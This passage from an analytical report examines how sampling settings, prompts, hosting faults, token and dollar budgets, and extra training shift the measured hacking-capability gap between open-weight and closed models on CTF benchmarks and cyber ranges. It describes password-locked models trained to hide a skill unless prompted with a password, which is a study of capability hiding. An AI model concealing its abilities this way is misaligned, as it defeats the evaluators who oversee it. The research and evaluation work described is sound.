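$T$ is the temperature. If one token is ten times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is about 66 times as likely at 0.55 and about 7 times as likely at 1.15. Higher temperatures therefore make a model's choices more varied, which could help it find a new line of attack or lead it to write nonsense.

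For Model E on InterCode, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 increased the number of distinct tool messages by 142% and cut the average score by 39%. Model F's scores hardly changed. The list of key findings reverses the two models, naming F as the sensitive one. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the report, repeats the mistake.

F may have been steadier because of two other settings. It could choose only from its 64 most likely tokens (top-k) and, among those, only from the most likely ones that together made up 95% of the probability (top-p). E had neither restriction, so a high temperature could make it pick very unlikely tokens that F's settings ruled out. Using the same temperature did not make the two models' replies equally random, and an evaluator who set it to 1.15 for every model would have penalised E for its other settings.

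### Missing tools and broken tasks

Taking away the shell tool or the Python tool lowered scores slightly. Both programs remained installed, so the agents worked around the missing tool, for example by running shell commands from inside a Python script. E had more trouble without the shell than F did. Working around the missing Python tool raised token use on InterCode about 13-fold for E and 120-fold for F. The prompts still listed the missing tools, so the agents probably wasted some effort trying to use them. In a test with a tight token budget, a missing tool could reduce the number of successes far more than it did here.

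Faults in the test environment may have affected the two models unequally. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of F's failed InterCode runs and 13% of E's, though it also counted timeouts and general file errors, some of which the agents may have caused themselves. In one task, the agents could not download a file they needed, and both models failed all ten attempts. In another, the prompt gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A more resourceful model can often work around a fault that stops a weaker one, so broken tasks can widen a gap for reasons other than hacking skill.

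### The CTFTiny study

In their AAAI conference paper *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) compared open-weight and closed models on CTFTiny, a set of 50 challenges. All seven models ran in the D-CIPHER scaffold, with one attempt per challenge, a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 and an output limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Challenges solved (of 50) |
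|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet (closed) | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 20 |
| Qwen3 (open) | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3 (open) | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 4 |

Shao and colleagues then varied temperature, top-p and the output limit, but reported the results only for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Claude solved the most challenges at a temperature of 1.0 and GPT-4.1 at 0.6, although GPT-4.1's total there was only one challenge above its baseline. Claude solved 32 to 34 challenges with top-p between 0.25 and 0.85, compared with 38 at a top-p of 1.0. Both models did best with an output limit of 4,096 tokens. Raising the limit to 8,192 cut GPT-4.1's total from 20 to 10.

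Shao and colleagues conclude that high temperature and high top-p help strong models. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because Claude's best result in all three comparisons is the same 38 challenges, solved with the baseline settings. If they reused one baseline run, luck in that run could explain all three peaks. GPT-4.1's loss of half its successes is less likely to be chance. It is also puzzling, because a higher limit on reply length doesn't force a model to write more. Shao and colleagues suggest that longer replies overwhelmed the model's attention.

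That drop is large enough to reverse a comparison between an open-weight and a closed model. GPT-4.1 solved six more challenges than Qwen3 when both had the 4,096-token limit, but with 8,192 tokens it solved four fewer than Qwen3 had at the lower limit. The three open-weight models ran only with D-CIPHER's default settings, through the hosting company Together AI. The study therefore can't show whether Qwen3 would also have done worse with the higher limit, whether it might have done better with some other setting, or how much of the open-weight models' deficit tuning would have removed.

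### Why a prompt may not suit another model

Developers usually improve a prompt by reading a model's failed runs and adding instructions to prevent the same failures, so the prompt becomes tailored to that model. For example, a prompt written for Model E might tell the agent to drop any approach that has failed twice. This could stop Model E from repeating failed approaches, but Model F, which already dropped approaches too early, might abandon some that needed only a small correction.

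Training also affects which instructions a model needs. Asking a model to think step by step is less useful if it already reasons at length before replying. A worked example can hurt performance if it shows commands in a different format from the one the model learned. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI's testing library gives reasoning models no general instructions but gives some Claude models a long set.

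Luck makes the problem worse, because if a developer tries ten prompts on one model and keeps the best, part of that prompt's advantage is chance and won't carry over to another model or even to new tasks. Automated prompt refinement carries the same risk. The joint exercise is only a weak test of whether prompts transfer, because the two variations its teams selected after first trying them on E didn't raise E's score either.

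Sometimes the mismatch is a missing prompt. compar:IA, a French government website where people compare chatbots, at first ran open-weight models without general instructions, whereas closed models typically come with some. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper about the site, acknowledges that this may have disadvantaged the open-weight models. One of these models, Chocolatine, needed its own instructions to perform comparably.

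Prompt effects can also be small. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and temperatures, and the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so chance could explain that range. A misleading instruction can do more harm to a hacking agent than to a model answering single questions, because it can affect every round.

Seah and colleagues recommend quick trials on a handful of tasks to find good settings for each model. These trials should catch a serious problem, such as E's decline at high temperatures. They won't reliably identify the better of two prompts that differ by five points, because results from so few tasks are too noisy.

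### What a host does to a model

Anyone who hosts an open-weight model has to rebuild much of the software around its parameters. The table lists the main places where this can go wrong.

| Part of the hosting | What it does | How it can lower a score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Turns the conversation and list of tools into a single text with markers | A missing marker leaves the model unsure whose turn it is |
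| Quantisation | Stores parameters at lower precision | Small errors can build up over a long reply |
| Context and output limits | Cap how much the model can read and write | The agent loses early findings or stops mid-command |
| Tool-call parser | Turns the model's text into a command for the scaffold | It discards a command with an unexpected label |

Hosts have a strong reason to quantise. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. *compar:IA* warns that some hosts may quantise models without disclosing it. But the programmer Simon Willison wrote in August 2025 that precision does not reliably predict how well a hosted model will perform, and that tool calls are especially easy to break.

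An open-weight model can produce far fewer valid tool calls when someone other than its developer hosts it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of Kimi K2 in which Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls from about 4,000 requests. When an engineer ran the downloaded model in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for hosting models, it produced 218.

There were three faults. vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. When an earlier message was empty, the template replaced it with a scrap of computer code, which confused the model. vLLM's parser also threw away valid calls if their labels didn't match the expected format exactly. These faults were unrelated to the model's ability. After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to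 about 1,000.

318 calls were still invalid, mostly because the model tried to use tools that weren't included in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools provided. With the corrected template, 76% of attempted calls in vLLM were valid. At that rate, if errors were independent, an agent would make ten calls without an error 6% of the time. Most scaffolds let an agent try again, so the errors wouldn't usually end an attack, but they would use up rounds and tokens.

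### Differences between hosting companies

Epoch AI ran gpt-oss-120B, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 and two Kimi K2 models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same. Scores differed between hosts for every model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the comparison for GLM-4.6 covered 15 hosts. Some returned empty or shortened replies, some had lower output limits than they advertised, and some rejected requests under heavy traffic. One route to gpt-oss did not apply the setting for how hard the model should reason, so low, medium and high all performed the same.

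The test exaggerates how much hosting affects a careful evaluation, because Epoch retried failed requests only three times before counting them as wrong answers, whereas in its normal work it would keep trying in most cases. But retries don't fix a low output limit or a lost setting. Epoch also found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. This matters for estimates of the capability lag, because evaluators want to test open-weight models as soon as they come out, when hosting faults are most common.

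Other measurements give a sense of the size of the differences:

- *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running gpt-oss-120B. The best and worst were 4.8 points apart on a combined quality score and 9.5 points apart on AIME 2025, a mathematics test. AIME has only 30 problems, so that is a difference of about three problems.
- In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sent the same requests for Kimi K2 Thinking to several hosts. Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls and Fireworks made 1,703, or 13% fewer. All of Fireworks' calls were valid, so the model was choosing to use tools less often, which a check of the format alone would miss.
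- MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark, depending on whether the tester used its own interface or the standard one modelled on OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI.

A host's price is a poor guide to its speed or context limit. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's price but varied much more in speed, and that context limits for the same model also differed. Speed can affect hacking scores when a test has a time limit, as in the 20-minute contests that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues held.

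Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that wrong temperature and top-p settings caused many of the odd benchmark scores people reported, but that differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts' were also widespread. Moonshot now publishes a wider set of checks, including a test of tool calls, a full coding task and a mathematics test that is long because short ones can hide damage from quantisation. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it benefits when other hosts look unreliable, but Epoch independently found similar problems. The range of checks also supports the earlier concern that CAISI's GPQA score for DeepSeek V4-Pro couldn't rule out faults in a long hacking run.

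### How far hosting could move the hacking gap

None of these measurements used hacking tasks, so the effect on the hacking gap is uncertain. As a rough estimate on CAISI's scale, if a poor host reduced an open-weight model's success rate from 50% to 40% across all the tests, its ability estimate would fall by about 70 points. The best US models were improving by 57 points a month, so the measured lag would be about 1.2 months too long. A fault as severe as the one in the first Kimi K2 test in vLLM would distort the result far more, but an evaluator would probably notice that the agent was hardly issuing any commands. A fault that lowers the success rate by ten percentage points is more likely to mislead evaluators, because the results look like those of a slightly weaker model.

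Hosting can also affect closed models' scores. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest versions available through the developers' programming interfaces (APIs), and found that scores from one can be a poor guide to scores from the other. Outsiders also can't see what a closed service adds to the model, such as extra instructions or filtering. But evaluators generally test closed models through the developer's own API, and the developer has a strong incentive to make the model work well there. Hosting faults are therefore more likely to lengthen the measured lag than to shorten it.

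Using the open-weight developer's own service would avoid most of these faults, but Moonshot's Enforcer doesn't come with the downloaded parameters, so a score from Moonshot's service may overstate what an ordinary user would get from a basic installation. A well-funded group could build something similar, so the developer's service is still a reasonable guide to the most the model can do. Privacy is the harder problem. Epoch notes that developers' services often offer weaker data security than other hosts, and secret hacking tasks sent to a developer could end up in the next model's training data. To avoid this, an evaluator can run public tasks on both the developer's service and another host, and use the other host for the secret tasks only if the results match.

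## Experiments that raise the token and attempt budget

Giving an agent more tokens or attempts usually raises its score. Like changing the scaffold, it can also change the gap between open-weight and closed models, because some models make better use of a bigger budget than others.

### One attempt against ten

Suppose that a model solves a task with probability $p$ in a single attempt and that its attempts are independent. It then fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

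$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 10%, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 65%. An evaluator who reported pass@1 for an open-weight model and pass@10 for an identical closed one would find a 55-point gap between them. Readers can't rule out this kind of error when a developer publishes a score without saying how many attempts it allowed, as with the two closed models in the CyberGym chart described earlier.

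In practice nobody knows $p$. If a model solves a task in $c$ of $n$ recorded attempts, the usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ would all be failures. With one success in ten attempts, a random five include the success half the time, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed 10% into the first formula gives 41%. This shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The formula with the fraction requires at least $k$ attempts, so ten attempts aren't enough to estimate a model's pass@50 without further assumptions.

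Evaluators need to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. Applying the formula to a model's average success rate gives the wrong answer, because the same average can come from very different mixtures of tasks.

| How an average of 10% comes about (invented) | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance on every task | 10% | 65% |
| A 20% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 10% | 45% |
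| Certain success on a tenth of the tasks, none on the rest | 10% | 10% |

Three models with these profiles would score the same with one attempt but differ by up to 55 points with ten. Hacking benchmarks usually contain a mix of tasks. A model may solve the easy ones every time and never solve the hardest because it lacks a necessary skill, so more attempts help only with the tasks in between. Attempts can also all fail for the same reason, as when no agent could download a file that an InterCode task required.

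### How scores grow with tokens

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests in which AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points. If a closed model gained 4 points per doubling and an open-weight model gained 2, the 4.3 doublings from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would widen the gap between them by about 9 points.

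Newer closed models gained more from larger token budgets than older ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, at an 80% success rate, one recent model could complete tasks that take a human about 40 minutes when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that take about 4 hours when given 50 million. AISI estimated that progress among models released over the past year was about 60% faster at the higher budget. A low limit therefore understates the newest models' lead over older ones. If open-weight models respond to extra tokens as older closed models do, a low limit will also understate how many points they trail the newest closed models by.

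The lag in months is less sensitive to the budget. An older closed model that matches an open-weight one at 2.5 million tokens may still match it at 50 million, even if both fall further behind the newest closed model. This happened with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in AISI's repeat of its short tasks.

More tokens can also narrow the percentage-point gap if the stronger model already scores near 100%. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's short-task suite with only 2.5 million tokens. Extra tokens could barely raise their scores on those tasks but could still raise a weaker model's.

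The most detailed study of token budgets on hacking tasks comes from five AISI researchers. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed ten models on 71 short hacking tasks and five models on the range "The Last Ones", with five runs per task. All the models were closed. To see whether a model was still improving at the token limit, the team compared its average score $y$ at the limit with its score at half the limit:

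$$g = \frac{y(\text{limit}) - y(\text{limit}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $g$ is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. The team treated a $g$ below 1 as a plateau. By this standard, all ten models were still improving on the short tasks at 50 million tokens, and three of the five models tested on the range were still improving at 100 million.

A gain of 1 point per tenfold increase is a low bar, since it means only 0.3 of a point between half the limit and the full limit. On the range, one extra step in one of the five runs would add 0.6 of a point, twice that amount. The results show that some runs were still making progress when they ended, but not that doubling the limit would have raised scores much. Of the two models that did level off on the range, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already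 completed most of the steps.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models did better on the short tasks because they solved more of the hard ones, succeeded more consistently, and needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve. However, AISI notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

The way an evaluator divides a token budget affects results, as does the budget's size. No model that AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had split 100 million tokens into ten runs of 10 million each, every model would have scored zero on complete attacks, and the gap between strong and weak models on that measure would have disappeared. On some other tasks, splitting the budget helps. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting 10 million tokens across ten runs on Terminal-Bench,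 the command-line benchmark, raised the average success rate from 65.7% to 72.0%, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Newer models generally gained less from the split, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with it. The team didn't repeat this analysis for hacking tasks.

### Whether a token limit holds back open-weight models

Some critics of the joint AISI and CAISI test suspect that the limit of 100 million tokens stopped Kimi K3 before it reached its best result, because the model uses a lot of tokens. Kimi K3 completed the range in one of its ten runs, so success was possible within the limit. But the published averages don't show whether the other nine runs were still making progress when they ended.

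A similar objection is less convincing for GLM-5.2, which stalled at step 11 after an efficient start. If the token limit were the only thing holding it back, it would probably still have been advancing at 100 million tokens. Critics also say that GLM-5.2 gets worse as its history grows. If they are right, summarizing its history earlier might help more than a larger budget.

A model that often hits a limit doesn't necessarily do much better when the limit is raised. In the joint testing exercise, Model E hit the token limit in most of its failed runs but gained almost nothing when the limit doubled. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), which tests circuit design rather than hacking, found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash hit the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts and the closed GPT-6 Astra in none. A shared limit can therefore interrupt an open-weight model far more often than a closed one, though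 some of those 51 attempts might have failed anyway.

Four pieces of evidence would help to test the claim about Kimi K3:

- **How each failed run ended.** A run that was still completing steps at 100 million tokens supports the critics, while one that had repeated the same commands for 60 million does not. McFadyen and colleagues published this kind of breakdown for Terminal-Bench, where 39% of failed runs with feedback exhausted their budget and the rest ended in repeated answers.
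- **Progress in individual runs.** An average can level off while one or two runs are still advancing.
- **Longer runs for every model.** The institutes could resume the unfinished runs with another 100 million tokens. The limit would have exaggerated the gap only if Kimi K3 then gained more than the closed models.
- **Earlier summaries at the same limit.** An improvement here would point to poor use of a long history as the cause.

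### Weighted tokens

The critics also object to how AISI counts tokens. A scaffold resends the model its history every round, and AISI's total includes this repeated text. If the history averages 100,000 tokens, a budget of 100 million lasts about 1,000 rounds, however little the model writes in each. An agent that works in many small steps can therefore use up its budget mostly on repeated text.

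Rereading is cheap, because hosts can store the repeated text in a cache. Digital Today lists GPT-5.4 mini's prices as $0.75 per million tokens of new input, $0.075 for cached input and $4.50 for output. Some evaluators therefore weight each type of token roughly by its cost. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of whether agents can turn their skills into cheaper tools, uses the formula

$$W = u + 0.1c + 2o$$

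where $u$ is the number of uncached input tokens, $c$ the number of cached ones and $o$ the number of output tokens. The table applies it to two invented agents that process the same amount of text.

| Agent | New input | Cached input | Output | Plain total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many short steps | 60,000 | 900,000 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 | 230,000 |
| Few long steps | 300,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |

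A limit of 1 million plain tokens would stop both agents here. With a limit of 1 million weighted tokens, the agent that takes many short steps could process about three times as much text as the other. The weights are also open to dispute. At GPT-5.4 mini's prices, output costs six times as much as new input, not twice as much. The other agent's run would then cost four times as much as the run with many short steps.

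The 1-million-token limit in CAISI's hacking tests applied to weighted tokens, with the weights defined in CAISI's earlier report on DeepSeek's models. The limit for SWE-Bench Verified was half that. Critics have claimed that AISI's 100 million tokens would count as only about 5 million in other evaluations. This would be true if 95% of the tokens were cached and the other evaluations ignored cached tokens. Under the weights in *Agent in a Bottle*, 100 million unweighted tokens count as at least 10 million.

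*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives a reason to worry less about whether to count cached tokens when studying a single agent. A model can hold only so much history, so its cached and uncached tokens eventually grow in proportion. On a logarithmic scale, counting the cached tokens then shifts the agent's whole curve sideways without changing its shape. In a comparison of two agents, however, one curve may shift further than the other, so the gap at a given token limit can still change.

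### Equal tokens, equal attempts or equal money

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, describes score at fixed expenditure as the typical way to report evaluations. Expenditure can be measured in tokens, attempts or money. Giving models equal tokens shows how well each uses a given amount of text. Giving them equal attempts shows how reliable each is, although one model may use far more tokens or money per attempt. Giving them equal money shows what a buyer gets for a given sum, and this comparison is by far the most favourable to cheap open-weight models.

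The table uses AISI's cost estimates, which assume each developer's advertised prices. In the last column, AISI compares GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Runs for $85 | Cost per reliably solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | $85 | 1 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $46 | 1.8 | $6.12 |
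| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | $85 | 1 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | 71 | $0.28 |

V4-Pro is 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per token but only 45 times cheaper per solved task, which suggests that it used about 60% more tokens than Opus 4.5 per solved task. GLM-5.2 is 1.8 times cheaper than Opus 4.6 per token and 2.5 times cheaper per solved task, so it probably used about a quarter fewer. These estimates assume a similar mix of cached and uncached tokens in both tests. They don't support the idea that open-weight models generally need more tokens, at least on tasks they can solve reliably.

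V4-Pro's price advantage depends on the closed model used for comparison. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% below to 41% above GPT-5.4 mini's, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Even if 71 runs of V4-Pro cost the same as one run of Opus, the two options may not be equally likely to succeed. If V4-Pro had a 5% chance of completing an attack in each run, 71 independent runs would succeed at least once 97% of the time. With a 1% chance per run, that would fall to 51%, and with no chance, every run would fail. A normal evaluation of about ten runs is too small to tell these cases apart. To measure how much cheap repeated attempts help, an evaluator has to run many of them, which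 is quite feasible at $1.19 each.

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. AISI explains that this figure should fall at first as the token limit rises, because very short runs seldom succeed, and then climb as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point may come at a different limit for each model, so a shared limit could be close to the cheapest for one model and wasteful for another.

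### A test with dollar limits

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested closed and open-weight models on 39 Cybench challenges with a limit on spending instead of tokens. Each model attempted every challenge three times in the same ReAct scaffold. The agents weren't told about the limit, and a run that exceeded it counted as a failure.

| Model | Limit per run | Success rate | Tool calls per run | Cost per successful run |
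|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | $2.10 | 94.1% | 21 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | $2.10 | 86.4% | 145 | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | $2.10 | 76.2% | 24 | $1.06 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $0.75 | 43.9% | 21 | $1.29 |

The last column shows the total cost divided by the number of successful runs. The paper's cost-per-solve figures are three times as high because the paper divides the cost of all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved per round. Both methods give the same ranking.

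V4 Flash is cheap per token, but it made seven times as many tool calls as GPT-5.5 and cost more per success. Its low price still let it beat Opus 4.8. With the same $2.10 limit, Kimi K3 scored 86.3%, 8 points behind GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2 scored 73.5%. Kimi K3's gap is much smaller than the one on AISI's range, but Cybench consists of short challenges with public solutions, and GPT-5.5 had little room to score higher.

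Kassianik and colleagues also replayed the records of finished runs and counted only the successes that had cost $0.80 or less. Both scores come from the same runs, so chance differences between runs don't affect the comparison. The Opus figures come from a separate run in June.

| Model | Solved for up to $0.80 | Solved with the full budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 |
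| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 |

The larger budget cut GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Flash from about 15 points to 8, and V4 Flash's lead over Opus 4.8 from about 20 points to 12. It therefore helped the open-weight model against GPT-5.5 but hurt it against Opus 4.8. These changes are uncertain because there were only 39 challenges, and the 95% interval for V4 Flash's gain runs from 4 to 17 points.

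V4-Pro's poor result is weak evidence of its ability, because its runs cost $0.57 on average and the $0.75 limit probably stopped many of them. That average is also surprisingly high, since $0.57 would buy 48 million tokens at AISI's prices, far more than a run with 21 tool calls is likely to use. Kassianik and colleagues accessed the open-weight models through outside hosts, used an average of three hosts' prices, and found that the share of cached input varied. Buyers without the developer's low prices and effective caching would get far fewer than 71 runs for the price of one Opus run.

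Refusals changed the comparison more than money did. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% at first, and all its failures were refusals. After the team's account passed an OpenAI identity check, Sol scored 87.2%. Kimi K3 went from 77 points ahead of Sol to 1 point behind. Kassianik and colleagues caution that the date and possibly OpenAI's systems had also changed, but the shift is so large that the first score is useless as a measure of Sol's skill.

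### When failed attempts have a cost

All these calculations assume that a failed attempt uses up tokens but has no other consequence. That is true on AISI's ranges, which have no active defenders. TechInformed points out that Kimi K3 also faced no penalty for commands that would set off security alerts. On a real network, a failed attack can lead defenders to reset passwords, fix the weakness or disconnect the affected machines.

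Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that each failure has a probability $d$ of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out for good. With unlimited attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

If $d$ is 20%, a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts gets in only 21% of the time, even with unlimited attempts. Without defenders, 71 attempts would give it a 97% chance. A model that succeeds in 60% of attempts gets in 88% of the time against the same defenders. An expensive, reliable model can therefore be more useful against a monitored target than many attempts with a cheaper, less reliable one.

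Cheap attempts keep most of their value when defenders can't detect them. An attacker can search downloaded software for flaws thousands of times without alerting anyone, or rehearse an attack on a copy of the target's systems. Criminals who don't care which company they break into can also move on to another after each failure. Comparing models at equal spending is reasonable in these cases, but it will overstate how well a cheap open-weight model would do against one well-defended network.

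## Experiments that train the model before testing it

Once a developer has released a model's parameters, anyone with enough computing power can train it further, including for hacking. Users of a closed model can do this only if its developer offers training as a service, and only on the developer's terms. A test of an open-weight model as released may therefore underestimate what a determined group could get it to do a few weeks later.

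Studies have found different gains from training a model for hacking before testing it. OpenAI put a large effort into training gpt-oss and found almost no gain, while researchers at Amazon raised a smaller model's score by half.

### Revealing a skill or adding one

Extra training can bring out a skill that a model already has or teach it a new one. If it brings out an existing skill, the original test understated the model's ability, and a better prompt might have produced the same score. If it teaches a new skill, the score depends on how much data and money go into the training. The model then has no fixed best performance, so an estimate of it means little unless the training budget is also given.

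*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do the task well. Asking the model to translate French words like a professional is reasonable, but including a French-English dictionary in the prompt isn't, because the dictionary supplies the skill. The paper acknowledges that this working definition leaves out skills that a little training would bring out. Those skills matter when a model is open-weight, because people who have its parameters could do that training.

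Evaluators usually can't tell whether training has recovered everything a model can do, because they don't know its full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the coding test, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters wrote code like a model with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password. The team then trained the model without the password and compared the result with its known best performance.

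On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than 4. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Models that learned from a weaker model's answers stayed below their known best, however many answers they saw. When the team had only weak examples but could check answers, it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This recovered most of the hidden performance if the weak examples were good enough.

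None of these tasks involved hacking, and a deliberately hidden skill may be easier to recover than one that a model fails to show for other reasons. Still, the results suggest, as a rough test, that training has probably revealed an existing skill if a handful of examples produces most of the gain, and has more likely taught a new one if scores keep rising as examples are added.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

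Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out the worst that attackers could do with it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then gave gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions, more reinforcement learning with the same software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

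The training set had 264 CTF challenges, some at high-school or college level and some without a rating. The model had a command line, security tools and a web browser, and the team blocked sites with solutions. The team used Cybench to decide when to stop training, and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. It also tested the model on five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. The only comparison model in the hacking tests was OpenAI's closed o3, which received no extra training.

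Training seemed to raise the score on the professional challenges slightly, but the new score was within the old score's confidence interval. On the ranges, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss on every test.

The team also tried training gpt-oss on challenges that a precursor of o3 had solved, and a scaffold in which the model proposed several next steps and chose the best. None of these methods added more than four points. Repeated attempts did help, but slowly. To estimate how slowly, the team fitted a curve to the professional scores:

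$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the usual formula for independent attempts. A value below 1 means that attempts tend to fail together, and it also roughly corrects for the mix of easy and hard challenges. The team estimates that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, for example, 367 attempts would be equivalent to only about six independent ones. Making that many attempts would be practical mainly where defenders can't detect the failures.

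Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain:

- **Refusals weren't holding the model back.** The original gpt-oss never refused a task in the hacking tests. In the study's biology tests, by contrast, much of the improvement came from removing refusals.
- **The browser was little use.** The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%.
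- **Most failures had little to do with hacking.** The model wasted time on slow commands, misused tools, overlooked hints and dropped promising approaches too early. It had already had extensive training in working as an agent, so a few hundred more challenges were unlikely to cure these habits.

The password experiments make the result more convincing. Reinforcement learning alone might have missed a hidden skill, because it can only reward successes that the model happens to achieve. But training on good examples, which recovered hidden skills efficiently for Greenblatt and colleagues, didn't help either, so gpt-oss probably had little hidden hacking skill.

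It is less clear whether more data could have taught the model new skills. Wallace and colleagues say their training set was fairly small and had no examples of unknown vulnerabilities in real software. They also used simple scaffolds, and the Incalmo experiments showed that scaffolds can make an enormous difference in attacks on whole networks. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, because the findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

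The researchers also admit that their biology tests underestimate what rival open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 could do at worst, because they didn't train those models in the same way. The hacking tests included no rivals, so it remains unknown how much the same training would improve their hacking. A model with less agent training than gpt-oss might have gained more from it.

### Larger gains in a smaller model

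*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 9,464 simulated records of agents solving CTF challenges, in which one language model played the agent and another played the computer. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, by the same team, used only 486 records, but these came from real attempts at working challenges. Both studies tested the models in the same scaffold on 323 challenges from three benchmarks.

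The table converts the published percentages into numbers of challenges. Models without a note on training are as their developers released them.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (of 91) | NYU CTF (of 192) | Cybench (of 40) | All (of 323) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 60 | 9 | 2 | 71 (22.0%) |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on CTF-Dojo | 76 | 20 | 7 | 103 (31.9%) |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Cyber-Zero | 75 | 26 | 7 | 108 (33.4%) |
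| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (open) | 75 | 12 | 11 | 98 (30.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 78 | 32 | 10 | 120 (37.2%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 79 | 35 | 12 | 126 (39.0%) |

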